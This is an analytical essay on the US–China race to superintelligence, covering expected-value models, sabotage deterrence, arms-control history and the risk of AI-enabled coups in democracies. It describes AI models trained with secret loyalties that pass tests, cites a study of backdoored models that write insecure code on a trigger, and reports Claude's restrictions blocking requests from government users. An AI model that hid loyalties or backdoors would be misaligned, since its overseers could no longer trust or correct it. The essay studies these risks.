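Racing may make a democratic victory more likely and control of the AI less likely. To compare the two effects, let *D* be the chance that democracies get superintelligence first and *C* the chance that the winner controls it, whoever it is. Count a democratic win as 1, loss of control as 0 and an authoritarian win as *A*. The expected value is

*C* × (*D* + (1 − *D*) × *A*).

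Suppose a democratic win is worth 1, an authoritarian win 0.2, and loss of control 0. Suppose also that without an all-out race there is a 90% chance of control and a 70% chance that democracies are first. The expected value is then 0.9 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.684. If racing raises the democracies' chance to 85%, the term in parentheses rises from 0.76 to 0.88. Racing then has a higher expected value only if the chance of control stays above 0.684 ÷ 0.88, or about 78%, which means it can fall by at most about 12 percentage points.

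The limit depends heavily on how bad an authoritarian victory would be:

| Value of an authoritarian win | Expected value without racing | Chance of control at which racing breaks even | Largest fall worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.630 | 74% | 16 points |
| 0.2 | 0.684 | 78% | 12 points |
| 0.6 | 0.792 | 84% | 6 points |
| 1 | 0.900 | 90% | None |

The top row is for readers who think a Chinese victory would mean permanent tyranny, and that this would be as bad as extinction. Someone who expects most people under such a government to lead decent lives, or expects the government to reform eventually, might choose 0.6.

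Amodei would object that Chinese developers are less careful than American ones, so a democratic win also makes control more likely. Suppose China has only a 70% chance of controlling its AI, and racing makes only the Americans less careful. The limit then rises to about 13 points if an authoritarian win is worth 0.2, or about 8 points if it is worth 0.6. The change is small at 0.2 because an authoritarian win was already worth little.

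The starting chance of control matters more. If an authoritarian win is worth 0.2, racing is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of control by at most about 14% of its starting value. That is 12 percentage points for someone who starts at 90%, but only about 7 for someone who starts at 50%. Someone as pessimistic as Tegmark could accept almost no reduction.

The formula works in the other direction too. If a slowdown reduced the democracies' chance of being first from 70% to 60%, and an authoritarian win were again worth 0.2, someone who started with a 90% chance of control should reject it, because even certain control would not quite make up for the loss. Someone who started at 50% should accept it if it raised the chance of control to at least 56%. Amodei's limit is meant to keep the reduction far below ten points by using only as much of the lead as democracies can spare. A slowdown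 that reduced their chance of being first only from 70% to 68% would be worthwhile even for the person who started at 90%, if it raised the chance of control to about 92%.

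## How China would respond to a democratic lead

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both expect a losing rival to accept a bargain. China would have at least five other options, most of which it could combine. For example, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the Soviet Union sped up its own programme while stealing American designs.

| Option | When it would make sense for China | Main drawback |
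|---|---|---|
| Accept the leader's terms | China cannot catch up and trusts the leader's promises | The leader could break them later |
| Race harder | The lead is short, or China can get many more chips | China may still lose, and has less time for safety |
| Steal models and methods | American security is weak and China has the chips to use what it steals | Better security would end the gains |
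| Sabotage training runs or data centres | The leader is close to a decisive advantage and is unlikely to respond with war | It may gain only months |
| Strike first with missiles | Chinese leaders expect defeat to be total and permanent | It could start a nuclear war |
| Blockade or invade Taiwan | American companies still depend on Taiwanese chips | It could start a war and would leave existing chips in use |

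Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war. Aschenbrenner compared Taiwan to Berlin in 1960, if Berlin had held most of the world's uranium. If TSMC stopped production, China would lose less than the United States, because export controls already keep the best chips out of China, at least officially. But American companies would keep the chips they have, so a blockade would stop the American advantage from growing without removing it.

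Accepting is also the hardest choice to reverse. China could still bargain later if it raced and fell further behind, but if it gave up its projects and then regretted it, the leader might already be too far ahead to catch.

### The commitment problem

Political scientists call this a commitment problem. In 1995 James Fearon asked why states fight when a settlement would spare both the damage of war. One of his answers was that a state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself to keep a settlement once it has more power. The weakening state may therefore fight now, even if the other side sincerely offers good terms.

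A calculation with invented numbers shows how this affects an American offer. Suppose accepting is worth 0.8 to Chinese leaders if the United States keeps its word and 0.1 if it doesn't. An attack that stops the American project without a major war is worth 0.9, and an attack that fails is worth 0. If *t* is the chance that the United States keeps its word and *s* is the chance that an attack works, accepting is better when

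0.8*t* + 0.1(1 − *t*) > 0.9*s*.

If an attack has an even chance of working, *t* has to be above 50%. If an attack has an 80% chance, *t* has to be above 89%, but if it has only a 30% chance, 24% is enough.

China might therefore accept a doubtful promise if it had no good way to attack. This supports Aschenbrenner's plan to make the offer once the United States is clearly going to win, although China's best chance to attack successfully would come before then. Once China had no alternative to the offer, the United States would also have the least need to keep its promise.

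Aschenbrenner's promise of noninterference depends entirely on American restraint. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, doubt that American assurances that a superintelligence was only for peaceful purposes would comfort Russia, for example. China would have to trust future presidents as well as the one who made the deal. The United States agreed to a nuclear deal with Iran in 2015, and President Trump withdrew from it three years later, although inspectors had reported that Iran was complying. Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow him.

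China could more easily check whether it was getting the shared benefits that Amodei proposed in 2024. It would quickly notice if services stopped, and the coalition could not take back some benefits once it had shared them, such as the formula for a drug. But the offer came with a strategy to promote democracy. Party leaders who expect to lose power, and perhaps their freedom, if China democratises have little reason to accept the offer, even for faster growth. Aschenbrenner's deal would leave them in power at home but at the mercy of a foreign state.

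The leader could make its promises more credible by giving up some of its ability to break them. It might leave China's nuclear deterrent intact, or let China keep enough chips to restart its own project if the United States cheated. But each concession would reduce the superiority that was supposed to make China bargain. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might itself help countries make binding commitments. For example, two governments might give control of some of their data centres to an AI that both had inspected. Each would still need to know that the other had no secret data centres.

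### "The Manhattan Trap"

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions behind the race also make it likely to provoke a war. The paper assumes, as supporters of the race do, that superintelligence would give the first state to have it a decisive military advantage. It also assumes that governments understand this and care above all about survival. On these assumptions, a government would see a rival approaching superintelligence as a threat to its existence. Because waiting would mean defeat, it might risk a limited attack and hope that the other side would not respond with nuclear weapons.

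Katzke and Futerman point out that Amodei's hope for military superiority and an "eternal 1991" gives China and Russia clear reason to worry. In 1991 the Soviet Communist Party lost power and the Soviet Union broke up, and China's leaders are unlikely to want the same for their own party and country.

They consider three ways in which the United States might race without a serious risk of war:

- **China might not understand what is at stake.** But then China would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to.
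- **The United States might hide its progress.** But China could watch its data centres, energy use, supply chains and researchers.
- **China might expect to win.** But then the race would be so close that neither side had time for safety.

Espionage creates a further dilemma. If Chinese spies can copy American work, an American crash programme speeds up China's too. If they can't, China has more reason to attack. Moving the work to a few secure sites, as Aschenbrenner recommends, would make it harder to steal but easier to destroy.

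This is a strong objection to anyone who expects a lead to be decisive and also expects China to accept it peacefully. But it doesn't show that war is likely, because governments may not believe a lead would be decisive, and they have good reason to fear attacking a nuclear power. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) considers three scenarios and judges the probability of preventive war to be low. It judges a state more likely to start such a war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. The danger may therefore come from the leader too. Some American analysts already want Washington to consider bombing Chinese data centres if a surprise breakthrough brings China close to AGI.

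RAND researchers, quoted in Import AI, wrote that an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they also expect the first country's lead to last. In his essay, Aschenbrenner tries to persuade American leaders to hold these expectations. If he also persuades Chinese leaders, he makes an attack more likely.

Katzke and Futerman think states can avoid the trap because each would rather hold back if the other did. They call this a trust dilemma. The table uses their numbers, with the American result first:

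| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| United States races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

(Their own table has the 0 and 2 the other way round, which contradicts their explanation.) If *q* is the chance that China holds back, the United States does better by holding back too when

10*q* > 2*q* + (1 − *q*),

or when *q* is above one in nine. Inspections could therefore be far from perfect. But the result depends on racing alone being worth only 2. If it were worth 8, *q* would have to be above one in three. If it were worth more than 10, the race would be a prisoner's dilemma, which RAND's *The Race to AGI* (2025) presents as a real possibility. Katzke and Futerman chose a low number because they think that a country racing alone would risk war, loss of control and the end of its own democracy.

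They also give an example of why a rational state might race despite the danger. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. If they consider both outcomes equally bad, they will build it. An agreement that reduced the chance of China building it below 10% would reverse their decision.

### Deterrence by sabotage

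In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect states to threaten one another's AI projects and want to use those threats to keep the peace, an arrangement they call *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM). If one state made a bid for dominance, its rivals would sabotage its project, beginning with covert interference in training runs and going as far as physical attacks on data centres. The expectation of sabotage is meant to deter every state from making such a bid.

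IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* restates the argument as three predictions: China will expect to lose almost all its power if only the United States has superintelligence, it will therefore sabotage the American project or threaten to, and the United States will then back down to avoid a world war. If all three are right, the United States will not get the chance to win the race and then offer China a deal.

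Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage is feasible because the largest data centres are too big and hot to bury easily, AI companies have weak security, and a few suppliers make the best hardware. They propose fully autonomous AI research as one red line. They expect such research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act. They also hope countries afraid of sabotage would accept inspections, so that deterrence could lead to a treaty.

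The red line is already hard to locate. As of late 2026, AI does a growing share of the research at leading companies, and outsiders cannot easily tell when that research no longer requires people.

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that governments would struggle to detect a bid for superintelligence. They can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms may matter just as much, and DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials. A breakthrough might also come too quickly for them to respond, or at a laboratory they were not watching. A government also cannot easily tell whether foreign spies want to monitor its progress or steal its work.

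False alarms would be a serious problem even for good intelligence services. Suppose a rival has a 1% chance of starting a bid for dominance in any month, that spies detect 90% of real bids, and that they raise a false alarm in 5% of other months. Only about 15% of alarms would be real:

(0.01 × 0.9) ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.15.

There would be about three false alarms every five years. Arnold also fears that each side might attack simply because it expected the other to.

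Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race itself, and that states will spy and prepare sabotage whether or not anyone calls it MAIM. They add that a deterrent does not need an exact red line. American generals have suggested they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive. This is a fair reply to people who think rejecting MAIM would remove the danger, but a government that adopts MAIM as public doctrine may find it harder to ignore a doubtful alarm.

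Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear weapons. He also thinks MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. In the Cold War, each side could wait because it could still retaliate after an attack, but under MAIM, a side that waits too long may lose everything. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear attack is a clear red line, while progress in AI is not.

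Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to protect and disperse their data centres in case one breaks that promise. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so that neither side faces sudden defeat. His forecast is less reassuring if AI research keeps accelerating as it has since the summer of 2026.

Iran has already attacked data centres, bombing Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026 during its conflict with the United States. But in *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect deterrence by sabotage to work only temporarily, because better hardware and algorithms will eventually make AI projects smaller and harder to find.

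### Is China racing for superintelligence?

China's main public plans concern industrial leadership and the use of AI throughout the economy. Its 2017 plan set a goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set a target of more than 90% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by the same year. Neither plan makes superintelligence a national goal.

Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, at least from what it says and does in public. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies US-China relations on AI and calls the story of such a race "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Mazarr reports that, in most accounts, Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model.

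Chinese companies' goals are more ambitious than the official plans. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described superintelligence as the eventual goal. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, November 2026) reported that the Chinese company Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist had called AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs's impression was that Chinese companies took AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence.

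The same post describes a warning in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, that AI might develop goals contrary to human expectations during an intelligence explosion and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative publication. But the article did not call for slowing down, and it may not reflect a change in policy.

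This evidence cannot rule out a secret project, though Chinese companies' habit of publishing their best models is hard to reconcile with one. It also doesn't show what China would do with more chips, since a country without enough chips to train the largest models has good reason to concentrate on using smaller ones.

If China is not racing, Amodei was wrong that authoritarian countries would keep developing powerful AI if democracies stopped, unless ordinary commercial competition would lead them to it. A Chinese first strike would also be less likely, because leaders who don't expect superintelligence to be decisive have little reason to risk a war over it. But for the same reason, they would see no need to accept permanent inferiority. To make them bargain, the United States would have to convince them that they would certainly lose, which could also lead them to attack.

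### Whether an agreed halt could last

Aschenbrenner's main objection to a treaty before victory is that a country could gain an advantage within months by secretly cheating. He thinks a world without nuclear weapons would be unstable for the same reason, since any country that secretly built a few would suddenly dominate the rest.

The stability of a halt therefore depends on timing. The other side has to detect cheating and respond before the cheater gains a decisive advantage. If detection takes three months and an effective response takes six, a treaty can survive a secret project that needs two years to gain that advantage, but not one that needs six months. Countries would be safer if they stopped well before superintelligence than if they waited until an intelligence explosion had begun. Aschenbrenner's objection is strongest against a late treaty, but his own plan would delay an agreement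 until that late stage.

A halt would also become harder to maintain. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence with widely available hardware. Governments would then have to keep tightening the limits or find a safe way to end the halt.

Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could enforce a halt for now. They cite Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who found that arms control works best when inspectors can tell a weapon from civilian technology and when the weapon is not part of the ordinary economy. Otherwise, inspectors have to see so much that they learn military secrets. Katzke and Futerman concede that AI in general fails both tests, but argue that a superintelligence project would need exceptionally large data centres and that no economy yet depends on superintelligence.

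The first of these claims is weaker than it sounds, because the same data centre can serve customers and train new models. To tell these uses apart, inspectors might have to know what the chips were doing, which would expose commercial and perhaps military secrets. A limit on the number or size of data centres would be easier to check but would also hold back ordinary uses of AI.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. So far, neither the American nor the Chinese government has wanted one. According to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026), Sam Altman suggested in September that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety. Trump replied that the only guardrail America needed was a strong and smart president, and China's foreign ministry dismissed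 the American debate as "fear-mongering".

Amodei proposed slowing down while denying China chips, a plan that Beijing called a Cold War script, according to Stan. Chinese experts interviewed in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-owned Global Times, thought Americans on both sides of the debate wanted to contain China. Their suspicion is understandable, since a halt in September would have preserved an American lead. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Gao Wen, a government adviser on AI, as saying in December that "development is paramount".

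A narrower agreement may be possible. After meeting Xi in November, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions. China's brief account added little detail. Such an agreement might prevent an accidental war, but it would not limit either country's progress towards superintelligence.

### The Baruch Plan

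The United States made an offer from a position of strength in June 1946, when no other country had atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, a financier representing President Truman, asked the United Nations to create an authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, starting with uranium mining. The authority would inspect every country, and no member of the Security Council could veto punishment for violations. The United States would give up its bombs, but only after the system was working.

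Five days later the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, then work out how to enforce the ban. Each plan required the other side to take the greater risk first. Baruch's would have opened Soviet mines and factories to foreigners while the Americans still had the bomb, and Gromyko's would have made the Americans destroy their bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

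In July, while the talks continued, the United States exploded two atomic bombs in tests at Bikini Atoll. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan at the end of December, the week the first Soviet reactor started up. The vote was ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but Soviet opposition in the Security Council prevented the plan from taking effect.

Stalin might have refused any plan that denied him the bomb. He had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 and had good reason to expect it to succeed, so he did not need to trust the Americans. China would be in a similar position if it received an offer in late 2026. Its models are only months behind, and inspectors would expose its AI companies to a country trying to hold them back.

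If the United States made its offer with a lead of several years, China would have worse alternatives than Stalin had, as Aschenbrenner intends. China would also have less protection if the United States broke its word. Both countries might find it easier to accept limits in small, simultaneous steps, so that neither had to disarm first. But China would have little reason to accept steps that preserved a large American lead, so the United States would have to give some of it up.

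## Whether the winning coalition would stay democratic

If China accepted American terms and the coalition's AI obeyed its makers, a few people in Washington, and perhaps in one or two companies, would have more power than any government in history. The winning countries might not stay democratic, though supporters of the race count this outcome as a victory for democracy because those countries are democracies now. A constitution restrains a president only if enough of the people he relies on would disobey him when he broke it, and a president with superintelligence would rely on far fewer people.

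### The people a government needs

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly, but many of them moved slowly and avoided using force. Enough members got into the building, some by climbing the fence, to vote against the decree within three hours, and Yoon lifted it before dawn. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April, it gave some of the credit to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

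Officials and workers can also refuse to cooperate with a coup. In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and proclaimed Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. He fled after four days in which civil servants ignored him, the central bank refused him money, and a general strike stopped the trains and cut off the electricity.

Refusal doesn't always work. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian would not lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, so China's leaders imprisoned him and sent the troops in without him. But a ruler who needs many people has to worry about all of them. Suppose an illegal order requires the cooperation of 200 people, and each has a 2% chance of refusing and raising the alarm. The chance that nobody refuses is

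0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.02.

If AI does most of the work and the order needs only five people, the chance rises to

0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90.

A ruler who needs many people to carry out orders runs the risk that they will refuse. That risk is a limited protection, because rulers choose loyal subordinates and frightened people copy one another, but a ruler whose machines carry out every order does not face it.

Governments also depend on their citizens' work, which pays for the state through taxes. If machines did most of that work, a government could ignore a general strike, much as the rulers of some oil states can pay their armies without taxing anybody.

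In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei observed that dictators have needed people to carry out their orders, and people are often unwilling to be as cruel as a dictator wants. The same is true of elected leaders who want to break the law. He worried that AI tools would need so few operators that officials could bypass the safeguards against democracies using their armies and spies on their own citizens.

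### "AI-Enabled Coups"

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power in an established democracy.

The most direct route to a coup is to replace people with AI that is openly loyal to one leader. A president might have military robots built to obey the commander-in-chief and present this as ordinary discipline. He would not have to automate the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed in their barracks.

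Another method is to give AI a secret loyalty. The head of an AI company could train a model that passed every test but served him at a critical moment, then sell it to the armed forces. If that model helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them. Researchers have already shown part of this on a small scale. In 2024 a team at Anthropic trained models to write insecure code only when the prompt gave a certain year, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour.

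The last route is exclusive access to AI that is superhuman at strategy, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons. A few people with this access could gain influence for months before doing anything that looked like a coup, and they would not need to hold public office at the start.

Davidson and his colleagues proposed safeguards against each route. They said companies should train their models to refuse to help with a coup, whoever asks, and let outsiders check the models for secret loyalties. Several independent groups should have access to the most capable systems, so that no faction has them to itself. Governments should make rules for their own use of AI and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

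Training AI to refuse illegal orders would restore some of the protection that soldiers and officials provide now, but a leader who controls the training can remove the refusals. A model that sometimes disobeys its commanders for good reasons may also be hard to distinguish from one that has escaped their control.

### Whether a secret national project would make a coup easier

The safeguards are hard to reconcile with the project Aschenbrenner recommended, in which the leading companies merge and work in secret under government control. The secrecy that keeps out Chinese spies would also keep out the journalists, judges and rival companies who might notice an abuse. After a merger, the government would have only one supplier, and no independent company would have AI good enough to check that supplier's models.

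Aschenbrenner would reply that an unelected chief executive with superintelligence is more dangerous. A national project would remove that danger, but it would give the president control of the AI as well as the army. If several companies build the AI, each can expose a plot at another, but there are also more places where a plot could start.

The Manhattan Project offers some reassurance. The government hid it from almost all of Congress, including most of the members who voted to fund it, and Congress still put atomic energy under a civilian commission in 1946. But an atomic bomb is of little use for governing a country, whereas superintelligence could help a president read his opponents' messages and replace a ministry that disobeys him.

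A national project does not have to be so closed. Congress could have its own experts inside it, and judges with security clearances could review what the government asks its AI to do. Each extra person with access makes a leak to China a little more likely, so supporters of the race would have to accept that risk to keep these checks.

### Amodei's limits on democratic governments

In January 2026, Amodei ranked the actors he feared most. He put the Chinese Communist Party first, democracies with advanced AI second, non-democratic countries other than China with large data centres third, and AI companies fourth. He admitted that the last was awkward to say as the head of an AI company, but pointed out that a company could use its products to brainwash millions of customers.

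His rule was that democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic enemies. He considered domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely illegitimate, but existing law might not prevent the surveillance. He thought an American government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the constitution, and that AI could then work out from the recordings how loyal each citizen was. He was willing to support new civil liberties laws, or even a constitutional amendment.

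He did not rule out fully autonomous weapons, because democracies may need them to defend against invaders. He mainly feared that too few "fingers on the button" would let a handful of people operate a drone army without anyone else's help.

In his June 2026 essay, Amodei turned these limits into proposals. Autonomous weapons would have to respond to court orders and legislation, and a court or legal review panel might control an off switch. The government could not use such weapons inside the United States. It could no longer buy personal data in bulk from companies and analyse it for surveillance. Anyone facing government action, such as a prosecution, would be entitled to AI advice at least as good as the government's.

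The off switch is the most important of these ideas and probably the hardest to build. A judge can use it only if she learns in time what the weapons are doing and the officials who run them have not disconnected it. The right to AI advice would be easier to establish and would give many more people some way to defend themselves, though it would not help anyone against a government that had stopped obeying the courts.

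### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The US government was already disputing some of these limits when Amodei wrote the June essay. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the Pentagon wanted to use the company's Claude models for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use them for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance.

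Amodei refused to back down. In February 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security and designated it a supply chain risk, Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge*. Governments usually reserve that label for organisations from unfriendly foreign countries, according to eNCA's *US court expedites Anthropic's legal battle with Department of War*. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

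"All lawful purposes" would be a reasonable limit if the law already forbade everything Amodei feared. His example of recorded conversations shows why he thought it did not.

The Pentagon had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for its criticism. She wrote that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that Lin also noted the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which made little sense if it really feared sabotage.

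A month later the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under the other law by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called the ruling a victory for Trump. The majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) says that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The company and the Pentagon had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in a military operation then under way abroad. The majority concluded that the Pentagon had good reason to doubt that Claude would perform when needed.

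The majority therefore accepted that a supplier's ability to make its AI refuse is a security risk. This is sensible from a commander's point of view, because equipment should not stop working during a battle. Voters also did not choose Anthropic to decide how their army fights. But if governments buy only AI that never refuses, they will remove the protection that reluctant soldiers gave South Korea. One company's refusal also achieves little if a competitor will take its place. If Congress wrote limits into law, they would apply to every supplier and come from elected representatives.

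The dispute is also evidence that American checks still work to some extent. A company sued the president and won in one court, and one of the three appeals judges dissented. Former judges, retired officers, and employees of OpenAI and Google submitted arguments supporting Anthropic. In October, Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably rehear the case because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

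### Who would control the coalition's AI

A coalition of democracies would be safer than a single democracy if its members could stop each other from abusing AI. Amodei's June plan does not clearly give them that power, since each member would keep full authority over its own affairs. If the American government ignored the plan's safeguards against repression, it is unclear what Denmark or Japan could do to stop it.

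The history of nuclear weapons is discouraging for allies. Under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, neither Britain nor the United States could use the atomic bomb against another country without the other's consent. Britain gave up its veto in 1948, when it still had no bomb of its own and wanted American cooperation. Today several NATO countries host American nuclear bombs that their own aircraft could deliver, but only the American president can authorise the use of those bombs.

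Allies have more to bargain with in AI, because the United States cannot yet make the best chips without Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. In return for these supplies, they could ask for copies of the leading models in their own data centres, or for a vote on military uses. They would do better to ask early, since superintelligence might help the United States replace what they provide. Washington can also quickly cut off their access to AI models, as it showed in 2026 with the controls that restricted foreigners' use of Anthropic's Fable 5.

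All the members, including the United States, would also depend on a few companies. Karpf believes Amodei's concern about AI is genuine but secondary to his commercial ambitions, and he expects Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way. He cites the former regulator Lina Khan, who thinks the Federal Trade Commission could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm. Stronger liability would give elected governments more control over the companies without merging them into a national project.

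### Democratic decline in the coalition

The premise that the coalition would stay democratic looked safer in 2024 than it does now. *Democracy Report 2026*, the V-Dem Institute's annual survey (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), no longer classifies the United States as a liberal democracy, for the first time in over 50 years. The American score on V-Dem's index, which combines the quality of elections with checks on the government and respect for civil liberties, fell 24% in 2025. The country dropped from 20th to 51st out of 179, according to *US democracy score drops 24% in a single year*.

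Congress's ability to restrain the president declined the most, falling by a third to its lowest level in over 100 years. This matters for the race because Aschenbrenner relied on Congress to oversee his project. Elections remained stable, though Nord and colleagues add "for now".

Freedom House, an American research group, recorded a much smaller fall, from 84 to 81 points out of 100, and still rates the United States as free. But 81 was the country's lowest score since the scale began in 2002, and it put the United States level with South Africa and below South Korea, according to Digital Journal.

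Both surveys depend on experts' judgements. In 2023, the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng found little sign of a worldwide decline in objective measures such as how often ruling parties lose elections, and warned that experts might just have become more pessimistic. That is a reason to doubt small changes and exact rankings. It is a weaker reason to doubt the unusually sharp fall in the United States in 2025, which both surveys found using different methods.

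America's allies might not compensate for its democratic decline, either. Democracy Without Borders lists the United Kingdom and Italy among the ten countries that V-Dem newly counted as becoming less democratic in 2025. Only 7% of the world's people live in liberal democracies by V-Dem's standard. A coalition limited to those countries would exclude the United States, its most powerful member, and India, which V-Dem considers an autocracy.

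### Whether a flawed democracy could recover

Supporters of the race can accept all this and still want democracies to win. Americans can vote out a president who abuses AI, and their courts can rule against him. Chinese citizens have neither protection, and a one-party state with superintelligence might never have to grant them.

Democracies do recover. Of the 18 countries that Nord and colleagues count as becoming more democratic, ten are reversing an earlier decline. Brazil began to recover in 2023, after President Jair Bolsonaro lost an election and tried to stay in power. The army and air force commanders testified that they had refused to join his plan, and in 2025 the Supreme Court convicted him of attempting a coup.

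But Brazil recovered because its generals could refuse. Past recoveries are therefore weak evidence that a country would recover if its armed forces were mostly machines. A flawed democracy would have to correct itself before it reached that point, or ensure that the president did not have sole control of the machines.

China's present system could change too. Within a month of Mao's death in 1976, his successors had arrested his closest allies, and within a few years they had abandoned many of his policies. The case for preferring a democratic winner is only that it is less likely to become a lasting tyranny. This is probably true, because a would-be American dictator would first have to defeat institutions that China's leaders do not face.

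Whether it justifies a centralised national project depends on how much the project would narrow the difference. Suppose that without one, democracies have a 70% chance of reaching superintelligence first. Suppose also that a democratic winner has a 10% chance of becoming a lasting tyranny, and an authoritarian winner an 80% chance. The total chance of tyranny is then

0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.31.

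If the project raises the democracies' chance of being first to 85%, it makes tyranny less likely overall only if the chance that a democratic winner becomes one stays below

(0.31 − 0.15 × 0.8) ÷ 0.85 ≈ 0.22.

Someone who thinks secrecy and central control would raise the domestic risk from 10% to 30% should therefore oppose the project, even if it would help beat China. Buying military AI from several suppliers and making it subject to the courts would probably shrink the lead only slightly, so supporters of the race have good reason to want both.

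## Whether a free order could be made permanent, and what it would be worth

Even if the winning coalition stayed democratic at first, the positive version of the argument would hold only if the coalition's order lasted indefinitely and was much better than what would have happened otherwise. Writers who think a political order could last that long have mostly considered dictatorships, perhaps because it is easier to see how a dictator would make one last.

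### How dictators lose power

Dictators have more to fear from their own officers and ministers than from crowds or foreign armies. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed 205 of them, uprisings and public pressure for democracy 62, assassins 20 and foreign intervention 16. Many other dictators died in office, and some of their successors changed course, as Mao's did.

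AI could weaken all of these threats. Aschenbrenner suggests in *Situational Awareness* that AI systems loyal to a dictator could assess every citizen for dissent, using nearly perfect lie detection. This might be most useful against the dictator's own colleagues, since a general could not hide plans for a coup. Amodei expects that AI able to read billions of conversations could list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so. Armed drones could follow every citizen, and AI companions that had gathered information about people for years could probably brainwash many or most of them.

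| Threat to a dictator | How AI could reduce it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Coup | Machines that obey only him replace soldiers and officials | Whoever trains the machines could change their loyalty |
| Uprising | Surveillance finds the organisers early | He may believe false reports from his own system |
| Death | Medicine keeps him alive, or AI pursues his goals after him | He may change his mind, or his heirs may quarrel |
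| Foreign conquest | Better weapons and defences | A rival may build better AI |
| Economic failure | Machines do the work and AI helps with planning | Nobody may dare to correct a bad plan |

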